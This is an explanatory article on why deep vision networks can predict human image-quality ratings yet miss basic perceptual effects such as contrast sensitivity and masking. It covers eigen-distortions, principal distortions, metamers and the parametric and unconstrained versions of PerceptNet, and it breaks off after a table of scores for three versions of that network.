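# Why deep networks can miss basic perceptual effects: the parts played by training data and built-in constraints

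## What are the basic perceptual effects, and when does a network reproduce one?

A deep network is a computer program made of many layers of simple units, each of which adds up weighted inputs from the layer below and passes on a transformed total. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Engineers use deep networks to recognise objects in photographs, and vision scientists use them as models of human sight. Some networks predict quite closely how people will rate the quality of a picture, yet can respond to a few faint stripes on a grey screen in a way no human observer would.

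Such patterns come from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how sensations depend on physical stimuli. Its best-established effects are a natural test for any model of vision because nearly everyone with normal sight shows them.

### Thresholds

A threshold is the weakest stimulus, or the smallest change in one, that an observer can reliably detect. Asking people whether they see something is a poor way to measure it, since a cautious person will say "no" to a faint light that a bolder person reports. Two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) avoids this problem. On every trial, the observer sees two patches, either side by side or one after the other, and must choose the one that contains a faint pattern. Someone who sees nothing will be right about half the time, so someone who is right on 90 trials in 100 has seen something, even if they feel unsure.

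The experimenter then varies the strength of the pattern to find the level that gives a fixed rate of success, commonly with a method called a staircase. *Training to improve contrast sensitivity in amblyopia*, a study of treatment for "lazy eye", lowered the contrast by 10% after three correct answers in a row and raised it by 10% after each error. This staircase settles where three correct answers in a row are as likely as not. If p is the chance of one correct answer, then p³ = 0.5 and p is about 0.79, which fits the 79.3% at which the study's staircase settled. Other laboratories aim for 75% or 82%, so thresholds from two studies can differ a little even when the observers are equally sensitive.

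### Contrast, fineness and the sensitivity curve

Contrast is how strongly a pattern departs from the average brightness or colour around it. Black print on white paper has high contrast, and a white plate on a white tablecloth has very little. Laboratory experiments usually use a grating, which is a set of soft-edged light and dark stripes. A grating that fades out towards its edges is called a Gabor patch. On a grey screen with a luminance of 100 units, the luminance of a grating with a contrast of 0.01 varies between 99 and 101 units.

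Spatial frequency is how fine the stripes are, in light-dark cycles per degree of visual angle. One degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. Tardif, Watson and colleagues (2021), in *The Curve Visible on the Campbell-Robson Chart*, give the example of a beach, where low frequencies carry the boundary between sand and water and high frequencies can carry the pole of a parasol several metres away. At twice the viewing distance, the same stripes fill half the angle, so their frequency doubles.

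People do not see all spatial frequencies equally well. The contrast sensitivity function (CSF) plots sensitivity, which is one divided by the threshold contrast, against spatial frequency. Tardif and colleagues measured it in 96 adults with gratings at seven frequencies from 0.5 to 30 cycles per degree. The curve is an upside-down U that peaked on average at 3.62 cycles per degree, with a sensitivity of about 294, which means observers could detect a contrast of about a third of 1%. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, place the peak between 2 and 4 cycles per degree, depending on luminance and other features of the pattern. They attribute the fall at high frequencies to the optics of the eye and the spacing of its colour receptors, and the fall at low frequencies to lateral inhibition, in which neighbouring cells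 suppress one another, helping vision to discount slow changes in lighting. People therefore miss both small print on a distant poster and the gentle shading that a window casts across a white wall.

The human contrast sensitivity function (CSF) changes with viewing conditions, so anyone comparing a network with it has to choose a set of conditions first. *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) combines data from 18 studies into one formula covering spatial and temporal frequency, colour, luminance, pattern size and distance from the point of gaze. Looking at a picture is also no substitute for measuring the CSF. Textbooks often print the Campbell-Robson chart, a grating that grows finer from left to right and fainter from bottom to top, and suggest that the visible outline of the stripes traces the reader's own CSF. When Tardif and colleagues asked observers to trace this outline,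 the adults' tracings peaked at average sensitivities between 550 and 730, far above the 294 measured in forced-choice trials, and were too narrow.

### Weber's law, masking and constancy

Weber's law states that the smallest noticeable change in a stimulus grows in proportion to the stimulus. If a patch must be 1 unit brighter than a background of 100 to be seen, it must be 10 units brighter than a background of 1,000, a contrast of 1% in both cases. In bright light, therefore, contrast sensitivity hardly depends on the light level, and a newspaper is as legible in sunlight as in a well-lit office. In dim light, sensitivity grows with the square root of the light reaching the retina (the DeVries-Rose law), so reading gets harder as evening falls.

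Masking occurs when a patterned background makes another pattern harder to see. A stain that is obvious on a plain carpet can go unnoticed on a busy one. Hassan, Wichmann and colleagues (2026), in *The spatial area of the normalization pool in early visual processing*, measured masking in seven observers, using a small target grating on top of a mask, a second grating of the same frequency and orientation. For targets away from the centre of gaze, the mask appeared on both sides of the screen for a fifth of a second, with the target on only one side. For targets at the centre of gaze, the two patches appeared one after the other. The threshold was the target contrast at which observers were 75% correct. At the centre, raising the mask's contrast from 15% to 40% raised the threshold by a factor of 1.4. Further out, widening the mask made the target harder to see, up to a width beyond which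 there was no further effect. At the centre, the mask's width hardly mattered, and Hassan and colleagues leave the reason open.

A mask can make a target easier or harder to detect, depending on the mask's contrast. Huang and Chen (2016), in *Contrast Gain Control in Plaid Pattern Detection*, varied mask contrast from zero to 0.4 and found that the target's detection threshold followed a dipper-shaped curve. A very faint mask of the same pattern as the target lowered the threshold, most of all when the mask was itself just at threshold. Stronger masks raised it, typically with a slope close to 0.6 on logarithmic axes. At that slope, a tenfold increase in mask contrast raises the threshold about fourfold, whereas Weber's law would give a tenfold rise.

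Cross-masking is masking by a background of a different frequency or orientation, and it is usually weaker than masking by a similar background. For example, a fine scratch is harder to see on finely woven cloth than on cloth with broad stripes. Huang and Chen tested orientation by setting the mask at right angles to the target. The dip in threshold vanished, and at mask contrasts of 0.1 or more, the threshold rose much less than it did with a mask of matching orientation. For frequency, *Release from Cross-Orientation Suppression Facilitates 3D Shape Perception* reports a comparison with three observers, using test gratings of 4 or 6 cycles per degree. A mask of the same frequency raised thresholds more than a mask of another frequency did, although the other mask was more conspicuous.

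Contrast constancy applies to patterns that are easy to see. Stripes on a shirt do not look paler as the wearer walks away, although their spatial frequency rises and the eye becomes less sensitive to them. The classic evidence, which Cai and colleagues reuse, is a 1975 experiment by Georgeson and Sullivan. Observers adjusted the contrast of one grating until it looked as strong as a reference grating of 5 cycles per degree. When the reference was faint, the matches followed the CSF, but when it was strong, equal physical contrast looked equal at almost every frequency. A model that only filtered images through the CSF would reproduce the matches for faint patterns but not for strong ones.

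### Divisive normalisation

Most accounts of masking rest on one calculation, divisive normalisation, also known as gain control. Cells in the primary visual cortex respond best to stripes of a particular frequency and orientation, and the activity of each cell's neighbours divides its response:

r = e / (b + Σ wⱼeⱼ)

Here e is the energy of the unit's own input, or how strongly the image matches the pattern the unit responds to best. The eⱼ are the energies of all units in the neighbourhood, including the unit itself. The weights wⱼ set how much each neighbour counts, and the constant b keeps the response to very weak input small.

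If b = 1, a test pattern has energy 4, and the unit's weight on itself is 1, the response without a mask is 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8. A mask that puts an energy of 20 into neighbouring units of the same preferred frequency, with weight 0.5, adds 10 to the denominator and lowers the response to 4/15 = 0.27. A mask of a different frequency with the same energy excites units with a smaller weight, say 0.05, so it adds only 1 and the response is 4/6 = 0.67. Strong masking by similar patterns and weak cross-masking both follow from weights that shrink as the difference in frequency or orientation grows.

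The formula also accounts for the dipper. In Huang and Chen's experiment, the mask had the same pattern as the target, so it drove the unit that detects the target. If energy is the square of contrast c, and b = 1, then r = c²/(1 + c²). The threshold for noticing a small increase in contrast is inversely proportional to the slope of this curve, 2c/(1 + c²)². The slope is zero at zero contrast, climbs to about 0.65 near c = 0.58, and falls to 0.16 at c = 2. A faint mask moves the unit to the steep part of the curve, where a small increase in contrast is easier to notice, while a strong mask moves it to the flat part, where the threshold rises again.

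Hassan and colleagues estimated the size of the neighbourhood by fitting a version of the formula to thresholds they measured away from the centre of gaze. The weights fell off as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.65 degrees for gratings of 1 cycle per degree and 0.16 degrees for gratings of 4 cycles per degree, so the neighbourhood's size was constant when measured in stripes.

### Getting a prediction out of a network

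A network turns an image x, which is a list of pixel values, into a list of responses f(x). To set these beside human data a researcher needs a read-out, a rule that turns internal responses into a prediction of what an observer would report. The simplest read-out takes two images and computes the distance between the two sets of responses:

d = ||f(x) − f(x′)||

The double bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each unit. For a detection test, x is a plain grey field and x′ is the same field with a grating on it. The researcher fixes one value of d and, for each frequency, finds the contrast at which the distance reaches that value. Plotting one divided by that contrast against frequency gives the network's sensitivity curve. For masking, x is the mask alone and x′ is the mask plus the target. For contrast constancy, the researcher finds the contrast at which a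 grating of a new frequency is as far from plain grey as the reference grating is.

The choice of rule can change the answer. A network with only two units might respond 3 and 4 to plain grey and 3.3 and 4.4 to a faint grating. The changes are 0.3 and 0.4, so d = 0.5. Another common rule uses the angle between the two lists of responses, which is zero here because both responses grew by 10%. The grating is therefore visible only under the first rule. Cai and colleagues tried several distances and kept the angle because it agreed best with the human data, which slightly favours the networks in the comparison. Martinez-Garcia, Bertalmío and Malo (2019), in *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded*, point out that vision scientists have not settled on the exponent for the sum either. Exponents larger than 2 give more influence to the few units that change most.

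Some researchers train a small classifier on top of the network to pick the higher-contrast image of a pair, much as in a 2AFC trial. Cai and colleagues object that training a classifier to compare contrast adds its own bias. Ashraf and colleagues report that the resulting sensitivity curves correlate with human ones but are too inaccurate to predict them. Hassan and colleagues use a read-out that comes closer to modelling the observer. They divide the difference between the responses to "mask plus target" and "mask alone" by the size of the random noise in those responses, then convert the result into a probability of choosing correctly. Most networks have no such noise, so they have no internal measure of how large a difference in responses must be for a change to become visible.

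A network has no viewing distance, so the researcher has to assume one. Cai and colleagues assumed 60 pixels per degree, which makes a 224-pixel image about 3.7 degrees wide. A different assumption would shift the network's whole curve along the frequency axis. They also fed in fractional pixel values, because the steps between pixel values in an ordinary 8-bit image are often too coarse to show the faintest contrasts people can detect.

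### Photographs with ratings

Thresholds are slow to collect. In the study by Tardif and colleagues, the 96 adults each completed 336 trials for a single curve. Image quality databases offer far more data. Each contains photographs and distorted versions of them (blurred, noisy, heavily compressed), and human observers have rated every version. A distorted image's average rating is its mean opinion score. Studies in this field often use the same three databases, and *Parametric PerceptNet* (Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2024) uses all of them.

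| Database | Original photographs | Types of distortion | Strengths of each | Distorted images | Agreement between simulated observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TID2008 | 25 | 17 | 4 | 1,700 | 0.86 |
| TID2013 | 25 | 24 | 5 | 3,000 | 0.83 |
| KADID | 81 | 25 | 5 | 10,125 | 0.78 |

For the last column, Vila-Tomás and colleagues drew artificial ratings using the average and spread of the real ones and correlated the results. They treat this correlation as a ceiling on what any model should reach. The ceiling is rough because an average over many raters is steadier than any single rater.

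To test a network on such a database, a researcher computes d between each original and its distorted version and correlates the distances with the mean opinion scores. A good network gives a correlation near −1, because a larger distance should go with a lower rating. Training can also adjust the weights to make this correlation as strong as possible. However, multiplying every distance by ten leaves the correlation unchanged, so this kind of training doesn't determine how large a distance is just visible. The choice of training images also matters. TID2008 and TID2013 share their 25 original photographs, so training a network on one and testing it on the other tests it on new distortions but not new scenes. Testing it on KADID adds new scenes.

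Threshold experiments can isolate one effect with an artificial stimulus, such as a striped patch on a striped background. When people rate a photograph of a compressed street scene, several effects act at once on an uncontrolled background. Martinez-Garcia and colleagues note that the rating databases contain many distortions on busy backgrounds, which involve masking, but no systematic set of examples of cross-masking between frequencies. A model they fitted to such ratings predicted the ratings well but still got cross-masking wrong.

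### What a network starts with

Many settings of a network's weights can fit the same examples, so what the network learns also depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever in its architecture or training favours some solutions over others independently of the data. Martinez-Garcia and colleagues compare the constraints in biologically inspired models to "a sort of Occam's Razor".

In vision models, the sharpest contrast is between unconstrained and parametric networks. An unconstrained (or non-parametric) network can set each filter weight to any value. In a parametric network, each filter must follow a fixed formula, and training adjusts only the few numbers in that formula. A filter of 30 by 30 pixels has 900 free weights in an unconstrained network. If the filter has to be a Gabor patch, a handful of numbers, such as its frequency, orientation and width, determine all 900. Vila-Tomás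 and colleagues built both kinds of network with the same eight-layer architecture, which follows the path from the eye to the primary visual cortex and has divisive normalisation between the filtering stages. The unconstrained version has 7,598,852 adjustable numbers and the fully parametric one has 1,062.

The formulas alone give the parametric networks an advantage before any training. Vila-Tomás and colleagues started each version 500 times from random values and, without training it, correlated its distances with the ratings in TID2008. The parametric networks reached stronger correlations, and their results varied less. A formula can also exclude something that the brain does. *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* describes a compact model with normalisation that predicts the responses of cells in macaque monkeys better than simpler models do. It comes close to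 the best convolutional networks, which have far more freedom, but does not match them.

### Direction, curve and size

Saying that a network "shows masking" can mean at least three things. The network may get the direction right, so that its thresholds rise on a patterned background, and rise more when the background resembles the target. It may get the curve right, with thresholds that dip at faint masks and then climb steadily as mask contrast increases. Or it may get the size right, so that a given mask raises its threshold by the same factor as a person's. Matching the size is demanding because the size of the human effect depends on the stimuli. Huang and Chen's slope of 0.6 implies that raising mask contrast from 15% to 40% should raise thresholds by a factor of 1.8, whereas Hassan and colleagues measured a factor of 1.4 with small targets at the centre of gaze.

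Martinez-Garcia and colleagues tested only whether a network's responses change in the same direction as people's. They fitted no experimental thresholds, and their stated aim was to rule out models that break the qualitative trend. Cai and colleagues used stricter tests. For detection and masking, they took the human threshold curve, sampled the network's distances at contrasts from half to double the threshold, and computed a rank correlation. The correlation approaches 1 when the distance grows steadily with contrast and stays about equal all along the human curve. For contrast constancy, they measured the error in the matched contrasts, which tests the size of the effect. A network can do well on direction and badly on size. Every network in their light-level test, for example, lost sensitivity in dim light as people do, but lost it faster. The same distinction applies to visual illusions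 and to the grouping of parts into wholes, where a network may shift its response in the human direction but by only a tenth of the human amount.

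## Can a network predict human ratings and still be wrong about what people see?

Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017) gave the first clear demonstration, in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, that a network can predict human ratings and still be wrong about what people see. They fitted several models to the human ratings of image quality in the TID2008 database, and three very different models predicted new ratings about equally well. For each model, they computed which change to a photograph should be easiest to see and which should be hardest, then measured how strong each change had to be before people noticed it. A model with 12 adjustable numbers did far better on this test than a network with 436,908.

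Researchers have found tiny changes to photographs that people cannot see but that make a network misname the object. These findings suggest that networks and people weigh changes to an image very differently. A fixed set of test photographs will rarely contain the changes that reveal this difference, which is a reason to look beyond ratings.

### From responses to thresholds

A network without internal noise has no detection threshold, so Berardino and colleagues assume that every unit's response carries independent random noise of equal strength. An observer who has only the noisy responses can then detect a small change to the image if it moves the responses further than the noise usually does.

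Fisher information, a standard tool of statistics, measures how sharply the probability of a set of responses changes with the stimulus. If f(x) is the list of average responses to an image x, and the noise in each unit has a variance of 1, the log probability of observing responses r is

log p(r|x) = −½ ||r − f(x)||² + constant

The slope of this expression with respect to the pixels is (∂f/∂x)ᵀ(r − f(x)). The table ∂f/∂x holds the rate at which each response changes with each pixel. The Fisher information matrix J is the slope multiplied by its own transpose and averaged over the noise. The noise terms average to the identity matrix and drop out, leaving

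J = (∂f/∂x)ᵀ(∂f/∂x)

Any small change to the image has a direction u, which is a pattern of pixel changes with a total length of 1, and an amplitude, which says how much of the pattern to add. J sets a floor on the smallest amplitude that anyone relying on the noisy responses could reliably detect:

T(u) ≥ β √(uᵀJ⁻¹u)

The unknown factor β depends on the strength of the noise and the experimental conditions. *A Metric for Three-Dimensional Color Discrimination Derived from V1 Population Fisher Information* (2026) applies the same reasoning to colour. The predicted thresholds around a given colour form an ellipsoid that is long in the directions where the Fisher information is small.

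An eigenvector of J is a direction that J stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue λ is the amount of stretching. Along an eigenvector the floor is simply β/√λ, so the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the change that should be most visible, and the one with the smallest eigenvalue is the change that should be least visible. These two changes are the model's eigen-distortions. If human thresholds sit at the floor, or at a fixed multiple of it, then β cancels and the model predicts a ratio:

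T(least visible) / T(most visible) = √(λmax / λmin)

Suppose an image has two pixels and a network has two units. The first unit's response rises by 3 when the first pixel's brightness rises by 1, and the second unit's response rises by 1 when the second pixel's brightness rises by 1, so ∂f/∂x = diag(3, 1) and J = diag(9, 1). The eigenvalues are 9 and 1, so the predicted ratio is √9 = 3, meaning that a change to the second pixel would have to be three times as large as a change to the first for people to notice it.

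Even a small photograph of 100 by 100 pixels gives a J with 100 million entries. Multiplying J by a single image takes little compute, though, and power iteration uses J only in this way. It starts from random noise, multiplies it by J, rescales the result to a length of 1 and repeats. In the two-pixel case, if both pixels start with equal values, the ratio between them goes from 1 to 9, then 81, then 729, until the change lies almost entirely in the first pixel. To find the least visible change, the researcher subtracts the largest eigenvalue from the diagonal of J and repeats the procedure. With two pixels, this gives diag(0, −8), and multiplying by it removes the change in the first pixel and leaves only the change in the second.

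### Very different models, similar scores

The generic network in the experiment had four layers of small filters whose weights could take any value. It had 436,908 adjustable parameters. Berardino (2018), in *Hierarchically Normalized Models of Visual Distortion Sensitivity*, puts the training set at 900 rated images and the test set at 800, so the network had about 485 parameters for each training image. It also used batch normalisation, which divides responses by their typical spread over a batch of training images. These divisors are fixed after training, so a busy background can't change them.

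Another model started from VGG16, a network that other researchers had trained to name objects in photographs. Berardino and colleagues kept its filters fixed and fitted only 13 weights, one for each filtering layer's contribution to the total distance.

The 12-number model, called On-Off, imitates the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex. It filters the image through two channels, one for spots brighter than their surroundings and one for darker spots. Each channel then divides its output by the local brightness and again by the local contrast, and both steps are forms of divisive normalisation. The filter and the two divisions each have two adjustable numbers per channel, which gives 12 in total. Berardino and colleagues also fitted three versions with parts removed to see which parts mattered.

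Training maximised the correlation between each model's distances and the mean opinion scores. The table gives the absolute value of this correlation on images held back from training.

| Model | Adjustable numbers | Local gain control | Correlation with held-out ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic four-layer network | 436,908 | none | 0.86 |
| Reweighted VGG16 | 13 | none | 0.84 |
| On-Off | 12 | brightness and contrast, two channels | 0.82 |
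| One channel of On-Off | 6 | brightness and contrast | 0.83 |
| One channel, one division | 4 | brightness only | 0.74 |
| One channel, filter only | 2 | none | 0.66 |

The generic network scores highest on this measure, by a small margin. Its score of 0.86 equals the agreement that Vila-Tomás and colleagues found between simulated observers on the same database, so it had hardly any room to improve. SSIM, a widely used formula for image quality, reached 0.74.

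### What observers could see

Berardino and colleagues computed both eigen-distortions of every model for six photographs and showed them to 19 observers. On each trial an observer saw the original photograph and a distorted copy in random order, for one second each, and chose the one that looked more distorted. Each distortion took 120 trials, and the threshold was the amplitude at which the observer was right 75% of the time.

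A model's score is the threshold for its "least visible" change divided by the threshold for its "most visible" change, averaged on a logarithmic scale over photographs and observers. If the directions a model picks are unrelated to what people see, both changes are about equally hard to see and the ratio is near 1. A model scores high only if people find its "most visible" change much easier to see than its "least visible" one. The baseline is a direct comparison of pixels, which predicts that all changes of equal size are equally visible.

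The models ranked differently by threshold ratio than by how well they predicted the ratings. All three models with local gain control had clearly larger threshold ratios than the generic network and the reweighted VGG16, including the four-number version, whose correlation with the ratings was only 0.74. Among the On-Off model and its reduced versions, those with more gain control made better predictions.

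*Visibility of eigen-distortions of hierarchical models* (Berardino, Laparra and colleagues, 2017) reported a pilot study with a single observer. For On-Off, the least visible change had to be about 380 times (2^8.57) as strong as the most visible one before the observer could see it. For a four-layer network with batch normalisation, the ratio was about 13 (2^3.68). A second four-layer network, which divided each response by the activity of its neighbours using fixed weights, correlated with the ratings as well as the first network did (0.86), but its ratio was only about 5.

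On-Off differs from the generic network in having gain control and very few adjustable parameters. Berardino and colleagues attribute its success to the structure they imposed, which left few parameters to train. The pilot network did badly with a form of gain control and many free weights, and the filter-only model, which had two adjustable parameters but no gain control, did worse than the related models. These two poor results suggest that gain control and tight limits on the weights work best together, though one of them rests on a single observer.

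### The layers of a recognition network

In a separate test with ten observers, Berardino and colleagues computed eigen-distortions from six depths of the original VGG16, which had not been trained on human ratings. The early layers predicted human sensitivity moderately well, and somewhat better than the generic network and the reweighted VGG16, which had both been trained on human ratings. No layer did as well as the gain-control models.

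Deeper layers did worse. The changes they predicted to be most visible were easier for people to see than those from early layers, but so, in general, were the changes they predicted to be least visible. People could therefore plainly see changes that barely affected the network's deep responses. Berardino and colleagues suggest two possible causes. A network that learns to name objects may learn to ignore too much, since a dog is still a dog in a blurred or grainy picture. The architecture may also contribute, as the deepest layer they tested has fewer outputs than the image has pixels, so some changes must leave all its responses the same.

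### Why the ratings could not tell the models apart

TID2008 contains 1,700 distorted images but only 68 distorted versions of each photograph, so its ratings can test at most 68 directions of change around each one. Even a photograph of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 independent directions. The four strengths of one type of distortion often change the image in much the same direction, which further reduces the number tested.

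Testing the network on held-out images doesn't help. Berardino points out that engineers chose the distortions because they are common in image processing, and that the training and test images probably cover much the same small region of all possible changes. A network with hundreds of thousands of free weights can fit human opinion in that region while its sensitivity elsewhere is almost arbitrary. In the On-Off model, by contrast, the gain-control formulas determine how the model responds even to kinds of change that no one has rated. Striped patches, the usual artificial stimuli, also fall outside the rated region, and researchers have since used them to test published quality metrics.

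Experimenters cannot measure human sensitivity to every possible change in an image. Zhou, Chun and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing neural models using their perceptual discriminability predictions*, estimate that a full description around a single image of 100 by 100 pixels would need about 300,000 thresholds, or 10,000 hours of one person's time. That is even assuming that human sensitivity varies along only 30 dimensions and that each threshold takes two minutes to measure.

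### Are extreme directions too harsh a test?

A model might be right about nearly every change and wrong only about the two extremes, where power iteration will expose any flaw. A reviewer for NIPS (2017), the machine-learning conference that published the study, raised a similar objection, calling the extreme distortions an "informative but limited" aspect of a model and questioning how far they could show that one model is closer to human perception in general.

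In his thesis, Berardino pooled the eigen-distortions of all the models, scaled them to the same small amplitude, and computed how large each one was according to every model, including those that had not produced it. He then correlated these distances with the human thresholds. The three gain-control models again had the highest correlations, well ahead of the best layer of VGG16. When he repeated the comparison with all the amplitudes that observers had seen, On-Off best explained their right and wrong answers. So the generic network's errors are not limited to its own eigen-distortions. However, every distortion in the pool was an extreme for some model, except the random noise used for the pixel baseline.

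He also checked the size of the predicted ratios, which the main score ignores, and no model got it right. The On-Off model and its one-channel version with both divisions predicted smaller ratios than people showed, so human sensitivity is even more uneven across directions than these models predict. VGG16's error grew with depth because the predicted ratio kept rising while the measured one fell.

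The assumption that every unit has equal noise is also questionable, because the noise in real nerve cells grows with their activity. When Berardino recomputed the eigen-distortions with this kind of noise, those of On-Off hardly changed, because gain control keeps the responses of different units at similar levels. Those of VGG16 changed a great deal and looked worse to him, but he did not measure new thresholds.

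Another reviewer pointed out that Berardino and colleagues had tested only the final layer of the generic network, although the early layers did best in VGG16. An earlier layer of the generic network might have matched the human observers more closely, and the gap to On-Off might then have been smaller.

### Two changes that separate many models

Eigen-distortions describe one model at a time, so they can't distinguish two models that share the same extremes but differ everywhere in between. Zhou and colleagues therefore look for the changes to an image for which two models' predictions differ most. One change maximises the ratio of the first model's predicted threshold to the second's, and the other minimises it. An observer sees the original with both altered versions and says which alteration is more obvious, and the answer favours one of the models. The researchers tried this on two small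 networks that compress and rebuild images of handwritten digits. The networks rebuilt the digits about equally well but had learned under different penalties on their weights, one of which encourages most weights to be near zero. With 200 digits, the two participants' answers favoured the network trained with that penalty on 78% and 80% of the images.

*Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to any number of models. A model's sensitivity to a small change u is d(u) = √(uᵀJu), the length of the shift in its responses. The principal distortions are the pair of changes u and v for which the log ratio log(d(u)/d(v)) varies most from model to model. Suppose one model is ten times as sensitive to u as to v, and another is ten times as sensitive to v as to u. A person whose threshold for v is eight times their threshold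 for u is eight times as sensitive to u, so their relative sensitivity is much closer to the first model's.

Principal distortions save observers a lot of time, because a set of sixteen models has 32 eigen-distortions but only two principal distortions. If each round of measurements let the researchers discard half of the models, they could narrow sixteen models to one in four rounds, using eight distortions in all.

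Feather and colleagues applied the method to On-Off and its three reduced versions. They scaled the two distortions so that each model in turn predicted they would be equally visible. The pairs looked most evenly matched for the full model and the filter-only model. The first result agrees with the 2017 threshold tests, but the second does not, because the filter-only model did worst of the four in those tests. Feather and colleagues judged the matches by eye and ran no formal experiment with observers.

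One study's results help separate the effects of architecture and training on what a network is sensitive to. The researchers compared several layers of AlexNet and ResNet50, which both learned to recognise objects from the ImageNet photographs. Across 100 photographs, AlexNet was more sensitive to changes in the busy, textured parts of an image, and ResNet50 to changes in the smooth parts. The same difference appeared across three copies of each network, each trained from a different random start. The networks still differed by architecture when they were trained on photographs repainted with unrelated textures, a treatment meant to make them rely less on texture.

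Adversarial training teaches a network with images that contain small changes computed to mislead it. When models trained this way were compared with standard versions of the same two architectures, the principal distortions separated them by training. The standard versions were more sensitive to what looked like unstructured noise, and the adversarially trained ones to smooth shifts of colour and to shading around edges. Retraining can therefore alter a network's sensitivity to small changes, but training on new pictures doesn't guarantee this. Architecture can also affect sensitivity. Feather and colleagues compared a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches before analysing it, with a more conventional network. The distortion that most affected the transformer contained a grid with the spacing of the patches.

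Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their method has limits. J describes a model only for very small changes to one image, so its predictions for a clearly visible change may fail if the model's responses are strongly nonlinear near that image. They measured no human thresholds, so their results show that AlexNet and ResNet50 differ but not which is closer to human vision.

### Newer tests with images made to order

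Researchers were building images to expose models' errors before eigen-distortions. Berardino and colleagues credit a 2008 method by Wang and Simoncelli, which changes an image so that one quality measure shifts as much as possible while a rival measure stays constant. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) argued more generally that when theories make similar predictions, only experiments for which their predictions differ can decide between them.

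A method related to the 2008 one is still used to test quality models. *SHAMISA* (2026), which introduces a network that rates images without seeing the originals, sorts a large pool of distorted images into bins that one model scores as similar in quality. It then picks the two images in each bin whose scores from a second model differ most. If one of the pair looks plainly worse, the first model has missed a visible difference in quality. The pool needs no human ratings, so it can be very large. But the images come from an existing collection, so the test can't explore the unfamiliar directions that power iteration finds.

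Other recent work uses metamers, which are images that differ physically but produce the same responses in a given system. The classic case is colour vision, where two different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical because the eye has only three types of colour receptor. Unlike a least visible eigen-distortion, which changes an image only slightly, a network's metamer may look nothing like the original photograph. Earlier research had found that people can recognise a network's metamers mainly when other networks can too, which suggests that some of what each network ignores is peculiar to that network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) built on this by making images that match the responses of several networks at once, switching between networks every few steps. For groups of convolutional networks, these images looked natural and recognisable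 even when they matched only the late layers, so some of the mismatch with people seems to be specific to individual networks and to cancel out in a group.

*MAME* (2025) uses feedback from observers to search for images that people can't tell apart. *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (2026) applies joint matching to models that predict activity in the human visual cortex, some with hand-designed features and some with features from trained networks. It tests whether an image that preserves the responses of one family of models also preserves those of another. This can show where the families disagree, but human observers are needed to determine which family is right.

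## What happens inside a vision model when its parameters are freed?

Eigen-distortions show that a model's sensitivity is wrong, but not where in the model the error arises. To locate the error, researchers need a network in which each layer has an intended job, such as PerceptNet. Hepburn, Laparra and colleagues (2019) arranged its layers to follow the path from the retina through the lateral geniculate nucleus to the primary visual cortex, and trained it on the human ratings of 1,428 distorted images from TID2008.

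PerceptNet's design fixed the order of the layers and the kind of operation in each but left the weights free, so the colour layer did not have to analyse colour. The network's predictions of human ratings showed no sign of a problem. With 36,300 weights, PerceptNet reached a correlation of 0.93 on the 272 TID2008 images held back from training, against 0.89 for AlexNet, which has about 24.7 million. On TID2013, PerceptNet scored 0.90 and AlexNet 0.93. As evidence that the network also worked like human vision, Hepburn and colleagues showed two of its 128 output channels, both responding mainly to medium spatial frequencies. Vila-Tomás and colleagues later examined every layer.

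### What each layer is for

Vila-Tomás and colleagues rebuilt PerceptNet with a formula for each layer, which is the parametric network with 1,062 adjustable numbers.

| Layer | Visual function | Formula | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compression of brightness, in the spirit of Weber's law | Each pixel value divided by a function of itself | 2 |
| 2 | Opponent colours | Three weighted sums of red, green and blue | 9 |
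| 3 | Adaptation to coloured light | Each colour channel normalised separately | 6 |
| 4 | Centre-surround cells of the retina and lateral geniculate nucleus | Narrow bell curve minus a wider one | 27 |
| 5 | Gain control in the lateral geniculate nucleus | Division by the activity of nearby points | 9 |
| 6 | Cortical cells tuned to frequency and orientation | 128 Gabor filters | 456 |
| 7 | Gain control in the cortex | Division by neighbours in position, frequency, orientation and colour | 425 |
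| 8 | Importance of each cortical channel | One weight per channel | 128 |

Human vision recodes the receptors' output into three signals, called opponent colours: light against dark, red against green, and yellow against blue. A centre-surround cell responds to a spot that differs from its immediate surroundings, so it picks out edges and ignores uniform areas.

The normalisation layers all use the formula r = x/√(β + Hx²), except that in layers 5 and 7 a weighted sum over neighbours replaces the Hx² term. Layer 1 starts with β = 0.1 and H = 0.5. With these values, raising a pixel from 0.1 to 0.2 increases its response by 0.27, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.03. The layer amplifies differences between dark pixels and compresses differences between bright ones. Red, green and blue share the same β and H, so the layer treats them identically.

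Half of the filters in layer 6 process the light-dark signal, in 4 frequencies, 8 orientations and 2 positions of the stripes. The two colour signals have 32 filters each, with only 2 frequencies, because people see fine colour patterns poorly.

The formula in layer 7 saves by far the most parameters. In the unconstrained version, the divisor of each channel can depend on all 128 channels at every position in a window, which takes 128² = 16,384 weights per position. This layer holds about 7.2 million of the network's 7.6 million weights. The original PerceptNet has only 36,300 weights because its filters are smaller. Vila-Tomás and colleagues widened them to match those of the parametric version because they thought small filters would favour the parametric network too much. The extra weights made little difference, since both unconstrained networks reach 0.90 on TID2013.

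### Three versions and their scores

Vila-Tomás and colleagues compared three versions of a vision model: an unconstrained network, a trained parametric version and a hand-set version. The last two start from the same values, which the researchers set by hand to resemble human vision. Training can change all 1,062 values in the trained parametric version, but only the 128 weights of layer 8 in the hand-set version, where layers 1 to 7 stay fixed.

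All three learned from TID2008. TID2013 served for validation, and KADID, with its new photographs, for the final test.

| Version | Numbers trained | TID2008 (training) | TID2013 (validation) | KADID (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 7,598,852 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Trained parametric | 1,062 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Hand-set | 128 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
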